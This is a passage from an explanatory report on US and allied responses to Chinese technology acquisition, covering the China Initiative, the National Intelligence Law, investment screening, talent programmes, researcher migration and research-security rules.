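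Olsen told reporters that he had seen no sign of bias in the department's decisions, and said in the speech that "genuine national security concerns" had driven them. This finding deserves limited weight because, by his own account, the review was forward-looking and meant to determine whether the programme still served the department's needs. The department published no comparison of how it had treated different groups, so outsiders cannot check his finding against Kim's figures.

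The practical change was that Olsen's division would now supervise the grant cases, weighing the evidence of intent and materiality and the connection to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their disclosures would be less likely to face charges. Under those rules, prosecutors might never have charged Chen or Tao.

Supporters of the programme believe the department gave in to political pressure. Ziemnick, in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative*, written for the National Association of Scholars, noted that the pressure on Joe Biden began before he took office. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group* cited Lieber's conviction and eight other successes from 2021. The best argument for their view is that Olsen agreed about the threat and denied that the programme was biased, so the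 main reason left to close it was its reputation. A dedicated programme can also build expertise that scattered prosecutors lack. Neither argument requires bringing back the grant cases. Andrew Lelling, one of the five original US Attorneys, whose office charged both Chen and Lieber, said in 2021 that the programme had lost its focus.

In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme called the "CCP Initiative", but the Senate did not vote on it. House appropriators pressed for the programme's return again in 2025. As of June 2026 it had not formally returned, though some lawyers said that it had in practice. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026), Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Chen, described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, and said that most of the investigations had not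 led to charges. His impression is not a count, because defence lawyers see only people who seek their help, but prosecution databases would also miss investigations without charges.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

A year after closing the China Initiative, the Justice Department set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force with the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls. The Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* lists the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' offices among the strike force's members. The strike force organised its work around technologies, including AI, supercomputing and quantum computing. According to Steptoe's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year in Review*, it targeted China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

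The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, IANS reported, citing The New York Times. They included the charges against Weibao Wang, the former Apple engineer, and the first indictment of Linwei Ding. Many of the others concerned smuggling controlled goods, often to Russia, rather than espionage. Prosecutors in these cases mostly had to prove that someone had taken files or shipped goods, which is a better basis for a prosecution than an omission on a grant form. Suspicions of selective prosecution continued, and the judge in Ding's case voiced them in 2025.

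The Trump administration later disbanded the strike force, according to six unnamed people cited by the Times, but Steptoe still treated the unit as active in a note to clients written after March 2026. A White House official responded to the Times by pointing to "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions". Prosecutors have kept bringing such cases, including those against the Ghandali sisters and Alfozan. In November 2026 the Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to stop foreign states, criminals and others from misusing advanced AI.

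## Chinese state plans, agencies and investment deals

At Linwei Ding's trial, prosecutors argued that he knew of China's national AI plans and wanted to advance them. Those public plans, along with Chinese laws, diplomats' reports and the trial of one intelligence officer, show which technologies the Chinese state wants and which bodies look for them abroad. These sources are much weaker evidence about any particular theft.

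### What the plans ask for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (English translation in Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time).

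The State Council acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had a serious shortage of experts. This list of weaknesses could indicate what China will try to steal, but it could just as well indicate which research grant applications will succeed.

Most of the remedies were domestic, such as research funding, tax breaks and AI courses in schools. A short passage on foreign resources promised help to Chinese AI companies that buy foreign firms, take stakes in them or open research centres abroad. It also invited foreign companies to open research centres in China. The plan contained no instruction to steal and called for stronger protection of intellectual property, but neither point is very reassuring, since no government would publish an instruction to steal.

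The State Council also wanted civilian and military users to share AI with each other, including for command systems and defence equipment. This is one reason foreign governments worry about sales to civilian Chinese firms, which may pass the technology to the military.

AI is much more prominent in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, than in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six. In the same forum, the analyst Paul Triolo called the plan more security-driven, with an "unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance". Its priorities include AI chips, the software that runs on them, very large computing clusters and possible routes to general AI. The defence publisher Janes noted that the plan also prioritises the army's shift to "intelligentised" warfare.

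EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, says China will adopt "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) gives the phrase as "extraordinary measures". The phrase is poor evidence of a plan to steal technology, because the sentences that follow it describe open competitions for research projects, prizes, and special arrangements for assigning experts. The plan also promises to open Chinese research programmes and facilities to foreign scientists.

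Self-reliance could increase or reduce espionage. A country that makes its own chips has less need for foreign ones, but until then it needs know-how that foreign companies won't sell or their governments won't let them sell.

### The bodies that look for technology

Several kinds of organisation pursue these aims, and most of them are not spy agencies.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) has a headquarters in Beijing and bureaus in the provinces and large cities. The bureaus run their own operations abroad, so a foreign company may attract the interest of an office in Nanjing or Shanghai rather than the headquarters.

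The Chinese army's intelligence services answer to the Central Military Commission, which also decides how they work with civilian agencies, according to *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a brief from Sweden's national China centre. In 2024 the army reorganised its hacking units into a separate Cyberspace Force.

The Communist Party's United Front Work Department cultivates people outside the Party but is not formally an intelligence agency. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likens the department's handling of overseas Chinese and other outsiders to running a recruited agent. United Front officials can pick up useful information this way even when their main purpose is political influence.

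**Science diplomats.** China's science ministry posts staff to embassies and consulates in 52 countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 642 reports that these diplomats filed between 2015 and 2020. Each report described a "cooperation opportunity" with a foreign company, university or inventor. Officials in China ask companies what technical problems are holding them back, and the diplomats look for someone abroad who has solved those problems. They may then advise a Chinese firm to buy shares, invest a particular sum or license a patent.

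Half of the projects concerned either biotechnology or AI, so AI's own share could be much smaller. Fewer than 12 percent of the projects, or at most 77, came from the United States, although China's consulate in Houston filed more reports than any other Chinese post until the US government closed it in 2020. More than 70 percent came from NATO members or countries that the United States formally designates as major non-NATO allies. Russia was among the four largest sources, so China's diplomats also look for technology in friendly countries.

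CSET examined 30 of the companies and found that about half had later formed partnerships in China or otherwise exposed their intellectual property. It concluded that the diplomats "seem to be successful", but the evidence for that is thin. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the share among all the companies could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Some of the companies may already have been looking for Chinese partners, which would give diplomats a good reason to write about them. The count also combines ordinary partnerships with losses of secrets.

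**Technology-transfer centres** are brokers, often government-backed, that match inventions with companies able to use them. Much of their work is domestic, because Chinese universities produce many discoveries that no company takes up. Some also organise trade fairs and investor meetings with foreign inventors. Like other sales pitches, presentations at these meetings are not secret, but an inventor keen to close a deal may reveal too much.

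Intelligence agencies also buy services from private companies. The Japan Times (2023) carried a New York Times report, based on internal memos, about meetings between Chinese spies and technology contractors during the pandemic. The spies complained that the cameras around Beijing's embassy district were not good enough, and asked for an AI program that would compile a dossier on every person of interest there and find their weaknesses. The memos do not show that the contractors stole anything to build it.

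### Inside the Jiangsu bureau

The trial of Yanjun Xu produced the best-documented public account of an MSS bureau at work. Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and worked in the Jiangsu branch's Sixth Bureau, which handles science and technology intelligence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he targeted leading aviation companies from at least December 2013, using aliases, front companies and universities to deceive their employees.

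Xu's usual method was to have a Chinese university invite a foreign expert to give a talk. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, he got a General Electric engineer to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2017. He later asked the engineer to bring a work computer to a meeting, but by then the FBI was posing as the engineer. Its agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

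The bureau combined this approach with hacking. Evidence at the trial connected Xu to two employees at the Chinese office of Safran, a French engine maker. One of them had physical access to a visiting French colleague's laptop and put malware on it, so the bureau did not need to break in remotely.

Xu was sentenced to 20 years in prison. He appealed, challenging the indictment, the expert testimony about his intent and the calculation of his sentence, but the appeals court rejected all three arguments in August 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A prisoner swap later cut short his sentence without overturning his conviction. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of the swap, which freed three Americans, Fox News reported. China did not name the Chinese citizens returned to it but said they had been held for "political purposes", according to the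 Associated Press (2024).

This case belongs under "ordered" because Xu was a state officer who asked for the secrets himself. Prosecutors could point to his job, his messages and his request for the computer, so they did not have to rely on the fact that aviation, like AI, was a national priority in China.

Xu was convicted of conspiracy and attempt, so his case shows how the bureau worked but not how often it succeeded. The case also covers only one officer in one province before 2019. No comparable trial has shown an MSS officer targeting an AI company. Still, the method would be easy to reuse against AI researchers, because they often receive invitations to speak abroad and nearly all of these invitations are genuine.

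### How far the duty to assist reaches

Xu worked for an intelligence agency, but foreign officials also worry about people who never have. They point mainly to Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 12 lets them form partnerships with people and organisations and entrust work to them. Anyone who obstructs the agencies can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

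Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the law shifted people's obligations "from intelligence 'defense' to 'offense'". An earlier law had required citizens to help stop foreign spies, but the new one required them to help China's own, without defining "intelligence" or giving anyone a clear right to refuse. NCSC (2023), a notice to American companies from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, similarly warned that Chinese laws "may" compel the companies' local Chinese staff to assist Chinese intelligence.

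Other lawyers read the duty more narrowly. Gu Bin, a Chinese law scholar, wrote that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, doubted that it was meant to make people gather information. The law penalises obstruction but sets no penalty for simply failing to help. Article 11 also describes the intelligence to be collected as information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security or interests, and an American company's training methods do not naturally fit that description.

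The text does not settle the dispute. Article 11 supports the narrow reading, but Article 2 counts "economic and social" development among the interests that intelligence work protects, and Article 10 lets agencies use whatever means are "necessary" abroad. The drafting history is also ambiguous. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final law mentions only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner saw this as a concession, while Carlsson thinks the drafters chose the broader word to leave nobody out. Carlsson's reading seems more likely to me, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense of the word.

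How far the law applies abroad is also disputed. Carlsson concludes that it covers Chinese citizens wherever they live, and that a Chinese parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate. A Chinese law firm writing for the telecoms company Huawei, which had an obvious interest in the answer, said that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

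The two sides are closer on what happens in practice. Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist whatever the law required. Carlsson says the duty confirmed an existing practice, which rested on the Party's power rather than on any statute. Chinese agencies can also pressure people who are not Chinese citizens but have relatives or property in China. American agencies can compel companies to hand over data too, but the companies can challenge the demand in court, and often do.

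The law therefore shows that Chinese agencies claim a power to demand help, but not that they have used it on a given engineer. It applies to more than a billion people, so an employer cannot use it to identify the few who have received a request. In November 2026, the political scientist Victor Shih said in *China's spy network in the Golden State* (Winton and Jarvie, 2026) that companies should protect their secrets with rules that apply regardless of race or nationality, and warned that a "witch hunt" would drive innocent scientists to China.

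### How a deal can carry secrets

According to CSET (2023), China encourages its companies to invest abroad in the emerging technologies it wants. These deals are legal if the parties follow investment and export rules, but they can still reveal more about the technology than the seller intended.

| Deal | What the foreign party lawfully gets | How more can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | Shares, and sometimes a board seat or technical reports | The investor passes the reports to a rival firm it also owns |
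| Acquisition | The company, its patents and its files | Little needs to leak, since the buyer owns the secrets |
| Joint venture | A share in a business that both sides run | Engineers on loan learn processes outside the agreement |
| Licence | Permission to use a particular technology | Technical support reveals how to make the next version |

An investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake. Suppose a foreign fund buys 6 percent of an AI start-up and receives only annual accounts, from which it learns very little. A second fund buys 3 percent but has the right to send an observer to board meetings, where the engineers explain why their last training run failed. The second fund has obtained an algorithmic secret without stealing anything. If its contract forbids sharing what the observer hears, passing the secret to a competitor could be trade secret theft.

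### How the United States screens investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. A full review has four steps:

1. The buyer and the American company file a notice describing the deal. This is usually voluntary, but the committee can open a review itself, even after the deal has closed.
2. For up to 45 days, officials examine the threat from the buyer, the weaknesses it could exploit in the American business, and the harm that might follow.
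3. If they still have concerns, they can investigate for another 45 days.
4. They clear the deal, agree on conditions (such as keeping the foreign owner away from source code) or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block or unwind it.

Before 2018 the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business, so the observer with a 3 percent stake would probably have escaped review. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act closed much of that gap. It extended reviews to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. It also made filing compulsory for some deals.

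The committee may still have no power over a small stake in an AI company whose software is not on export-control lists, because it defines critical technologies largely by those lists. An early version of the bill would also have covered some technology transfers to foreign joint ventures, but Congress dropped that part and left such transfers to the export-control system.

A 2018 study for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped make the case for the reform. In it, Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh reported that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture-capital deals between 2015 and 2017. The figure is now out of date. It is also easy to misread, because it includes deals even if the Chinese investor supplied a small part of the money and learned nothing confidential.

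Direct investment, which includes buying whole companies, has since collapsed. By the research firm Rhodium Group's estimates, Chinese companies invested about $46 billion in the United States in 2016 and about $5 billion in 2018, and annual totals have stayed far below the peak. The new law cannot explain most of the fall, because Congress passed it only in August 2018. American officials were already treating Chinese buyers more strictly, and Beijing had begun restricting how much money its companies could take abroad. (China also restricts foreign purchases of its own AI companies.)

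In February 2025 President Trump ordered the government to use the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to restrict Chinese-linked investment in American technology. An investor who cannot buy a stake may give up, invest in another country or look for a less open route, and investment totals cannot show which of these happened.

### Nexperia and G42

Two disputes outside the United States show how hard it can be to tell a security problem from a commercial one.

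Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. They are not AI chips, but the dispute over Nexperia concerned what an owner may do with a company's technology. Chinese investors bought Nexperia from NXP in 2017, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech later took control. In 2022 Britain became the first country to intervene, ordering Nexperia on national security grounds to sell most of a chip factory in Wales.

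In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, citing serious shortcomings in how the company was run and a risk that its know-how would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam then suspended its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. The concerns before the court included orders Nexperia had placed with another chip company that Zhang owned. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company and kept Zhang suspended.

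Wingtech denied wrongdoing. An owner who moves Nexperia's work to another of his companies may be helping himself at Nexperia's expense, which would be a problem whatever his nationality. The Dutch government did not have to show that a Chinese official had asked for the technology, because the emergency law was meant to keep essential goods available.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, raised fears that American technology would leak to China through a third country. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42 over alleged links to China's military. G42 denied such links and said it had sold its Chinese investments.

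That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that included security commitments to the American and Emirati governments. Washington's main lever over the deal was its control of AI chip exports, because CFIUS mainly reviews foreign investment and the investor here was American. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. G42 is building a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies, the first part of which was due to open in 2026.

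The approval shows that American officials came to see the risk as manageable, or as worth taking for the business and the alliance, but it does not disprove the earlier suspicions. No court has found that G42 passed American technology to China.

### How much of this is espionage

Defenders of China's approach can point out that most of the activity described here is open and lawful. Companies everywhere buy competitors, license patents and read published research, and governments help them. American and European embassies have science attachés too. William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, told Winton and Jarvie that China's methods had grown since the 1950s from espionage and purchases to include academic collaboration, investment and "systematic exploitation of publicly available research".

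The reply is sound but incomplete. Nobody has measured what share of China's foreign technology arrives lawfully, because successful thefts stay hidden, but the lawful share is probably large. The critics' best answer is that the lawful and unlawful routes serve the same aims. CSET found that state support gives "ostensibly private" companies easier access to foreign technology than they would have alone. That may be unfair to competitors, and a government may reasonably want to block some of the deals, but this does not make them espionage.

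Suppose one of the diplomats' reports recommends that a Chinese company buy a tenth of a German start-up with a new way of linking AI chips. The start-up refuses, and a year later its design files turn up on the Chinese company's servers. The report would prove that an official wanted the technology and had told the company about it, which is more than a national plan could prove. It would not prove that the state directed the theft, because the official recommended a purchase, and after the refusal the company might have stolen the files on its own or hired an engineer who brought them along.

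## Talent programmes and academic exchange

When a Chinese company cannot buy a foreign technology, it can try to hire someone who understands it, and the Chinese state often helps to pay. Chinese authorities have launched more than 200 talent programmes, according to SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. Joining one is not itself a crime, but some recruits have hidden a second job from their employer, and others have taken files.

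### From application to contract

A recruiter usually makes the first approach. A Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times in 2023 found more than a dozen advertisements for one programme on LinkedIn and a Chinese platform. A headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. The city of Huzhou offered employers up to 1.5 million yuan (about $210,000) for the same service. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes documents from an overseas-Chinese database at Jinan University in Guangzhou, which it connects to a Communist Party effort to spot ethnic Chinese chip experts abroad. An entry in such a database shows only that someone in China is interested in the expert.

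Applicants describe their careers and what they would do in China. An academic proposes a line of research, while an entrepreneur proposes a product and explains who would buy it. A chip designer almost has to offer to design chips, and may be tempted to offer an employer's unpublished circuit too. Reviewers then choose among the proposals, sometimes after a presentation in China, and successful applicants sign a contract with a Chinese university or company.

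The Excellent Young Scholars Fund (Overseas), which China advertises in English, pays 1 million to 3 million yuan ($137,000 to $411,000) for research. Recruits also receive salary and housing money, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *SUEP invites global talent to join new round* (2025). Under Zhejiang province's Kunpeng Plan, the city of Wenzhou could spend up to 200 million yuan on one recruit, including a personal reward, housing and start-up funding.

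The most important terms in a talent programme contract are those that affect the recruit's existing job. The Excellent Young Scholars Fund requires winners to resign from their overseas post and work full-time in China for at least three years, so the two employers never compete for their time. By contrast, prosecutors said Charles Lieber's contract with Wuhan University of Technology committed him to at least nine months' work a year, and to publishing papers and applying for patents in the university's name, while he was a full-time professor at Harvard. In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee described other contracts that required recruits to keep the terms secret, hand over intellectual property or recruit colleagues.

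### From Thousand Talents to Qiming

China started its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008 and at first published the winners' names. CSET's *Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military* found public lists naming 3,586 people who won awards from the youth branch between 2011 and 2018. In October 2018, as American investigators took an interest, the Chinese government began deleting references to the plan. It told recruiters to keep the name out of written notices, according to the USC US-China Institute.

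Thousand Talents was officially replaced in 2019 by a plan for recruiting foreign experts. Reuters found that the main successor was Qiming ("Enlightenment"), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. Qiming covers sensitive fields such as semiconductors and typically offers signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. Its winners are not listed publicly.

Secrecy about who joins talent programmes may hide wrongdoing, but it may also protect innocent scientists from investigation. After 2018, a scientist in the United States whose name appeared on a participant list could expect a visit from the FBI, even if they had disclosed everything. Either way, outsiders can no longer check who joined.

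Generous offers also fail more often than one might expect. Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. Two people told Reuters that many Chinese chip experts abroad distrusted the political environment and doubted that the programmes would last.

### Recruitment, double employment and theft

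| | Lawful recruitment | Undisclosed double employment | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Changes jobs and takes general skills along | Holds a Chinese post and hides it from an employer or funder entitled to know | Takes secrets that belong to someone else |
| Evidence that settles it | A resignation and a new contract | Two overlapping contracts and a false or incomplete form | Copied files, and proof that they were secret |
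| Usual result | None | Dismissal or lost grants, sometimes charges | Prosecution or a civil suit |

Evidence of the conduct in one column does not prove the conduct in another. Most of the academics prosecuted under the China Initiative were accused of the conduct in the middle column, but the public often thought they were accused of the conduct in the right-hand column.

Chenguang Gong applied to talent programmes and also stole files from an employer. Gong designed specialised chips, and in January 2023 a research company near Los Angeles hired him to manage the design of infrared sensors. Between 30 March and 26 April he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to personal storage devices. They included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space and sensors that warn aircraft of heat-seeking missiles. He copied more than 1,800 of the files after accepting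 a job with one of the company's main competitors.

Investigators then found that Gong had applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022, while working for other American technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes several of the proposals. In 2014 he offered to produce analogue-to-digital converters like those his employer made. A video for a 2020 application showed the model number of a sensor that a former employer had developed. In a 2019 email he wrote that, because he worked for an American military company, he "took a risk" by travelling to China for the programmes, and that he hoped to contribute to China's "high-end military integrated circuits".

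This is much better evidence of a wish to help a foreign state than prosecutors had against Linwei Ding, who applied to a programme only after his thefts. Gong had stated his wish years before he copied the files. He pleaded guilty only to one count of theft of trade secrets, so no court had to decide whom he meant to benefit. The Justice Department did not report any application after 2022, any payment for the 2023 files, or any transfer of them to China. Prosecutors called the theft the culmination of a long pattern of stealing for China's military. The job offer from a competitor suggests a more ordinary motive, and he may have had both.

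The case therefore stays at "stood to benefit" on the four degrees of state involvement. The judge sentenced Gong to 46 months, nearly four times Ding's term.

### Who goes back and how they do

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) asked whether the youth branch attracted the best scientists and whether its recruits did well in China. Their study, *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, published in *Science*, compared 399 scientists who accepted awards between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who turned them down.

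Scientists who turned down China's Young Thousand Talents programme had stronger records than those who accepted. They had published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39 for those who accepted, and 89 percent already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 percent. So the programme mostly recruited good scientists who did not yet have their own laboratory. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* adds that very few of the recruits were non-Chinese.

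Shi and his colleagues then matched each returnee with a scientist of similar education and early performance who had stayed in academia abroad. The returnees went on to publish 27 percent more papers. They were also the last-named author, usually the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers. After the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, that ratio fell to 1.4.

Money and students therefore explain much of the returnees' success, without any need to assume that research was stolen. But the study is weak evidence against theft because it counted academic papers, and an engineer who brought a stolen chipmaking process to a factory would not publish it.

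The best evidence on how many AI researchers return to China is a small study that followed the same people over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who were at American institutions in 2019 and had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. The study classified employers by headquarters location, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having stayed.

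The figure is close to the historical rate for doctoral graduates. Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Remco Zwetsloot found in 2022 that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017. There is no equally good long-run rate for AI doctorates alone.

The larger change is among people who never leave China. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025:

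| Share of top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, working in China | 57% | 69% |

Far more researchers still move from China to the United States than the other way. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

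The exact shares are less certain than they look, though the shift towards China is too large for problems with the data to fully explain. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from profiles that researchers fill in themselves, and that the study covered only about 40 percent of the authors. Conference data also miss people whose employers don't let them publish, probably including many researchers at the leading American companies.

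### Military scientists abroad

Some visitors to foreign universities work for China's armed forces. *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018) is a study of them by Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank part-funded by Australia's defence department. Joske estimated that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007, including about 500 to the United States and a similar number to Britain. The number of papers co-written by Chinese military scientists and foreign scientists rose from 95 in 2007 to 734 in 2017.

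These cases have plenty of evidence of a state's involvement and little of theft, the reverse of the insider cases. A state paid the visitors, but most of them said where they came from and worked on research their hosts meant to publish. That is not espionage, though a host may still not want to train another country's weapons engineers.

Dozens of the visitors hid their military employer, including at least 17 who went to Australia. Some named an institute that no longer existed. A false affiliation denies the host the chance to refuse and is the strongest sign of bad faith in Joske's data. It does not show what the visitor took home. The total number of visitors is also small compared with ordinary academic exchange. More than 360,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States in 2017–18.

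### The allegations at Stanford

In May 2025 The Stanford Review, an independent student newspaper, said in *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford* that China was running a widespread intelligence-gathering campaign at the university. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen students, professors and China specialists, most of them anonymously.

In the incident reported in most detail, someone calling himself Charles Chen falsely claimed to be a Stanford student and contacted several students on social media, nearly all of them women researching China. He offered to pay for one woman's trip to Beijing and asked her to move their conversation to the Chinese version of WeChat. Specialists who spoke anonymously thought he was probably working for the Ministry of State Security. The approach resembles a recruitment attempt, but the targets studied China rather than AI.

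Other sources said that some of Stanford's roughly 1,100 Chinese students report to handlers, and that intelligence collection is extensive in AI and robotics. The reporters also pointed to the China Scholarship Council, a state funder that requires its students to send regular reports on their research to Chinese diplomats. Any scholarship body may ask for progress reports, but a record of who works on what would help an intelligence officer decide whom to approach. Matthew Turpin, a former White House official who spoke on the record, said that Chinese police had called in students' relatives to press the students for information.

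The only court case the newspaper cited is weaker than its readers would have thought. Prosecutors charged Chen Song, a visiting researcher, in 2020 with hiding her links to the Chinese military on her visa application. They dropped the case in July 2021, which the article did not mention.

In its *Statement in response to Stanford Review article* (2025), Stanford University said that it was looking into the reports, consulted federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and did no classified or secret research. It neither confirmed nor denied the main claim. In a separate policy statement, *Statement on Foreign Engagement and Support for University Researchers*, it warned that generalised accusations had made some researchers of Chinese origin feel targeted, and that xenophobia could "delegitimize serious security concerns".

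The allegations therefore belong under "reported from unnamed sources". Students under pressure from a government that can reach their parents have good reason to stay anonymous, so the lack of names does little to weaken the allegations. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether "a number of students" is a few or hundreds, or whether they passed on laboratory methods or information about classmates' politics.

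### Joint papers

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. According to Stanford's 2023 AI Index, the number of these papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, when it was 2.5 times the number written jointly by British and Chinese researchers. Growth slowed to just 2.1 percent in the last year of that period.

More recent figures on collaboration between American and Chinese institutions look flat. *Wired* used an AI coding tool to check author affiliations at NeurIPS, and found that 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 in 2025 had authors from both countries' institutions, about 3 percent in each year. Joint papers are a poor measure of espionage because their content is public. They do indicate how much contact there is, and through that contact researchers on either side can share unpublished ideas.

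### Research-security and visa rules in 2026

American policy is based on a directive that Ronald Reagan signed in 1985. Under it, the government should leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classify whatever it needs to keep secret. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

Under export controls, if an American laboratory shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, even in California, the law normally treats this as an export to China and may require a licence. Information that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication is exempt. Suppose a visiting Chinese doctoral student joins a project on a new way to train language models, and the laboratory intends to publish the results. The laboratory needs no licence to share this research with the student. If a chip company then lends the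 laboratory a confidential processor design for the project, the design stays controlled, and the student may not see it without permission. The exemption also does not apply if a sponsor can veto publication.

Since about 2019, the US government has added conditions to federal research funding. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists disclosure requirements, bans on joining certain foreign talent programmes, and compulsory training. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in a "malign" programme from federally funded projects. A programme is malign if it has a sponsor such as a Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean institution and pays people to do something improper, such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding their participation. Giving a paid lecture in Shanghai does not normally count as taking part in a malign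 programme.

Critics in Congress think the existing restrictions are too loose. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticised the Defense Department for still allowing fundamental research with organisations on its own list of Chinese military companies, and for blacklisting only a small fraction of China's known talent programmes. A proposal to deny federal research money to scientists who work with any of a wide range of Chinese institutions passed the House in 2025, but Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill.

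Visa rules are less targeted. Remco Zwetsloot, Emily Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk estimated in 2021 that the 2020 ban on Chinese graduate students and researchers with military-linked ties could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The ban was still in place in November 2026, when Damien Ma, co-author of the Carnegie study, called for its repeal. The administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China, by contrast, is trying to attract foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and large grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

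Other countries screen by subject. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive fields to get security clearance, and Canada denies federal grants for sensitive research, including AI, to projects whose members have ties to listed foreign institutions.

### Weighing openness against risk

Advocates of tighter rules can cite military scientists who lied about their employer and a chip designer who spent eight years offering military technology to China's talent programmes. They can also note that visitors learn things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed. Universities are badly placed to notice any of this, because good visiting researchers ask a lot of questions, as do people gathering intelligence.

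The most consequential transfers of knowledge may be lawful. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American start-ups now use. He stole nothing, so tighter security would not have stopped him. The United States could have prevented this only by keeping him out or persuading him to stay.

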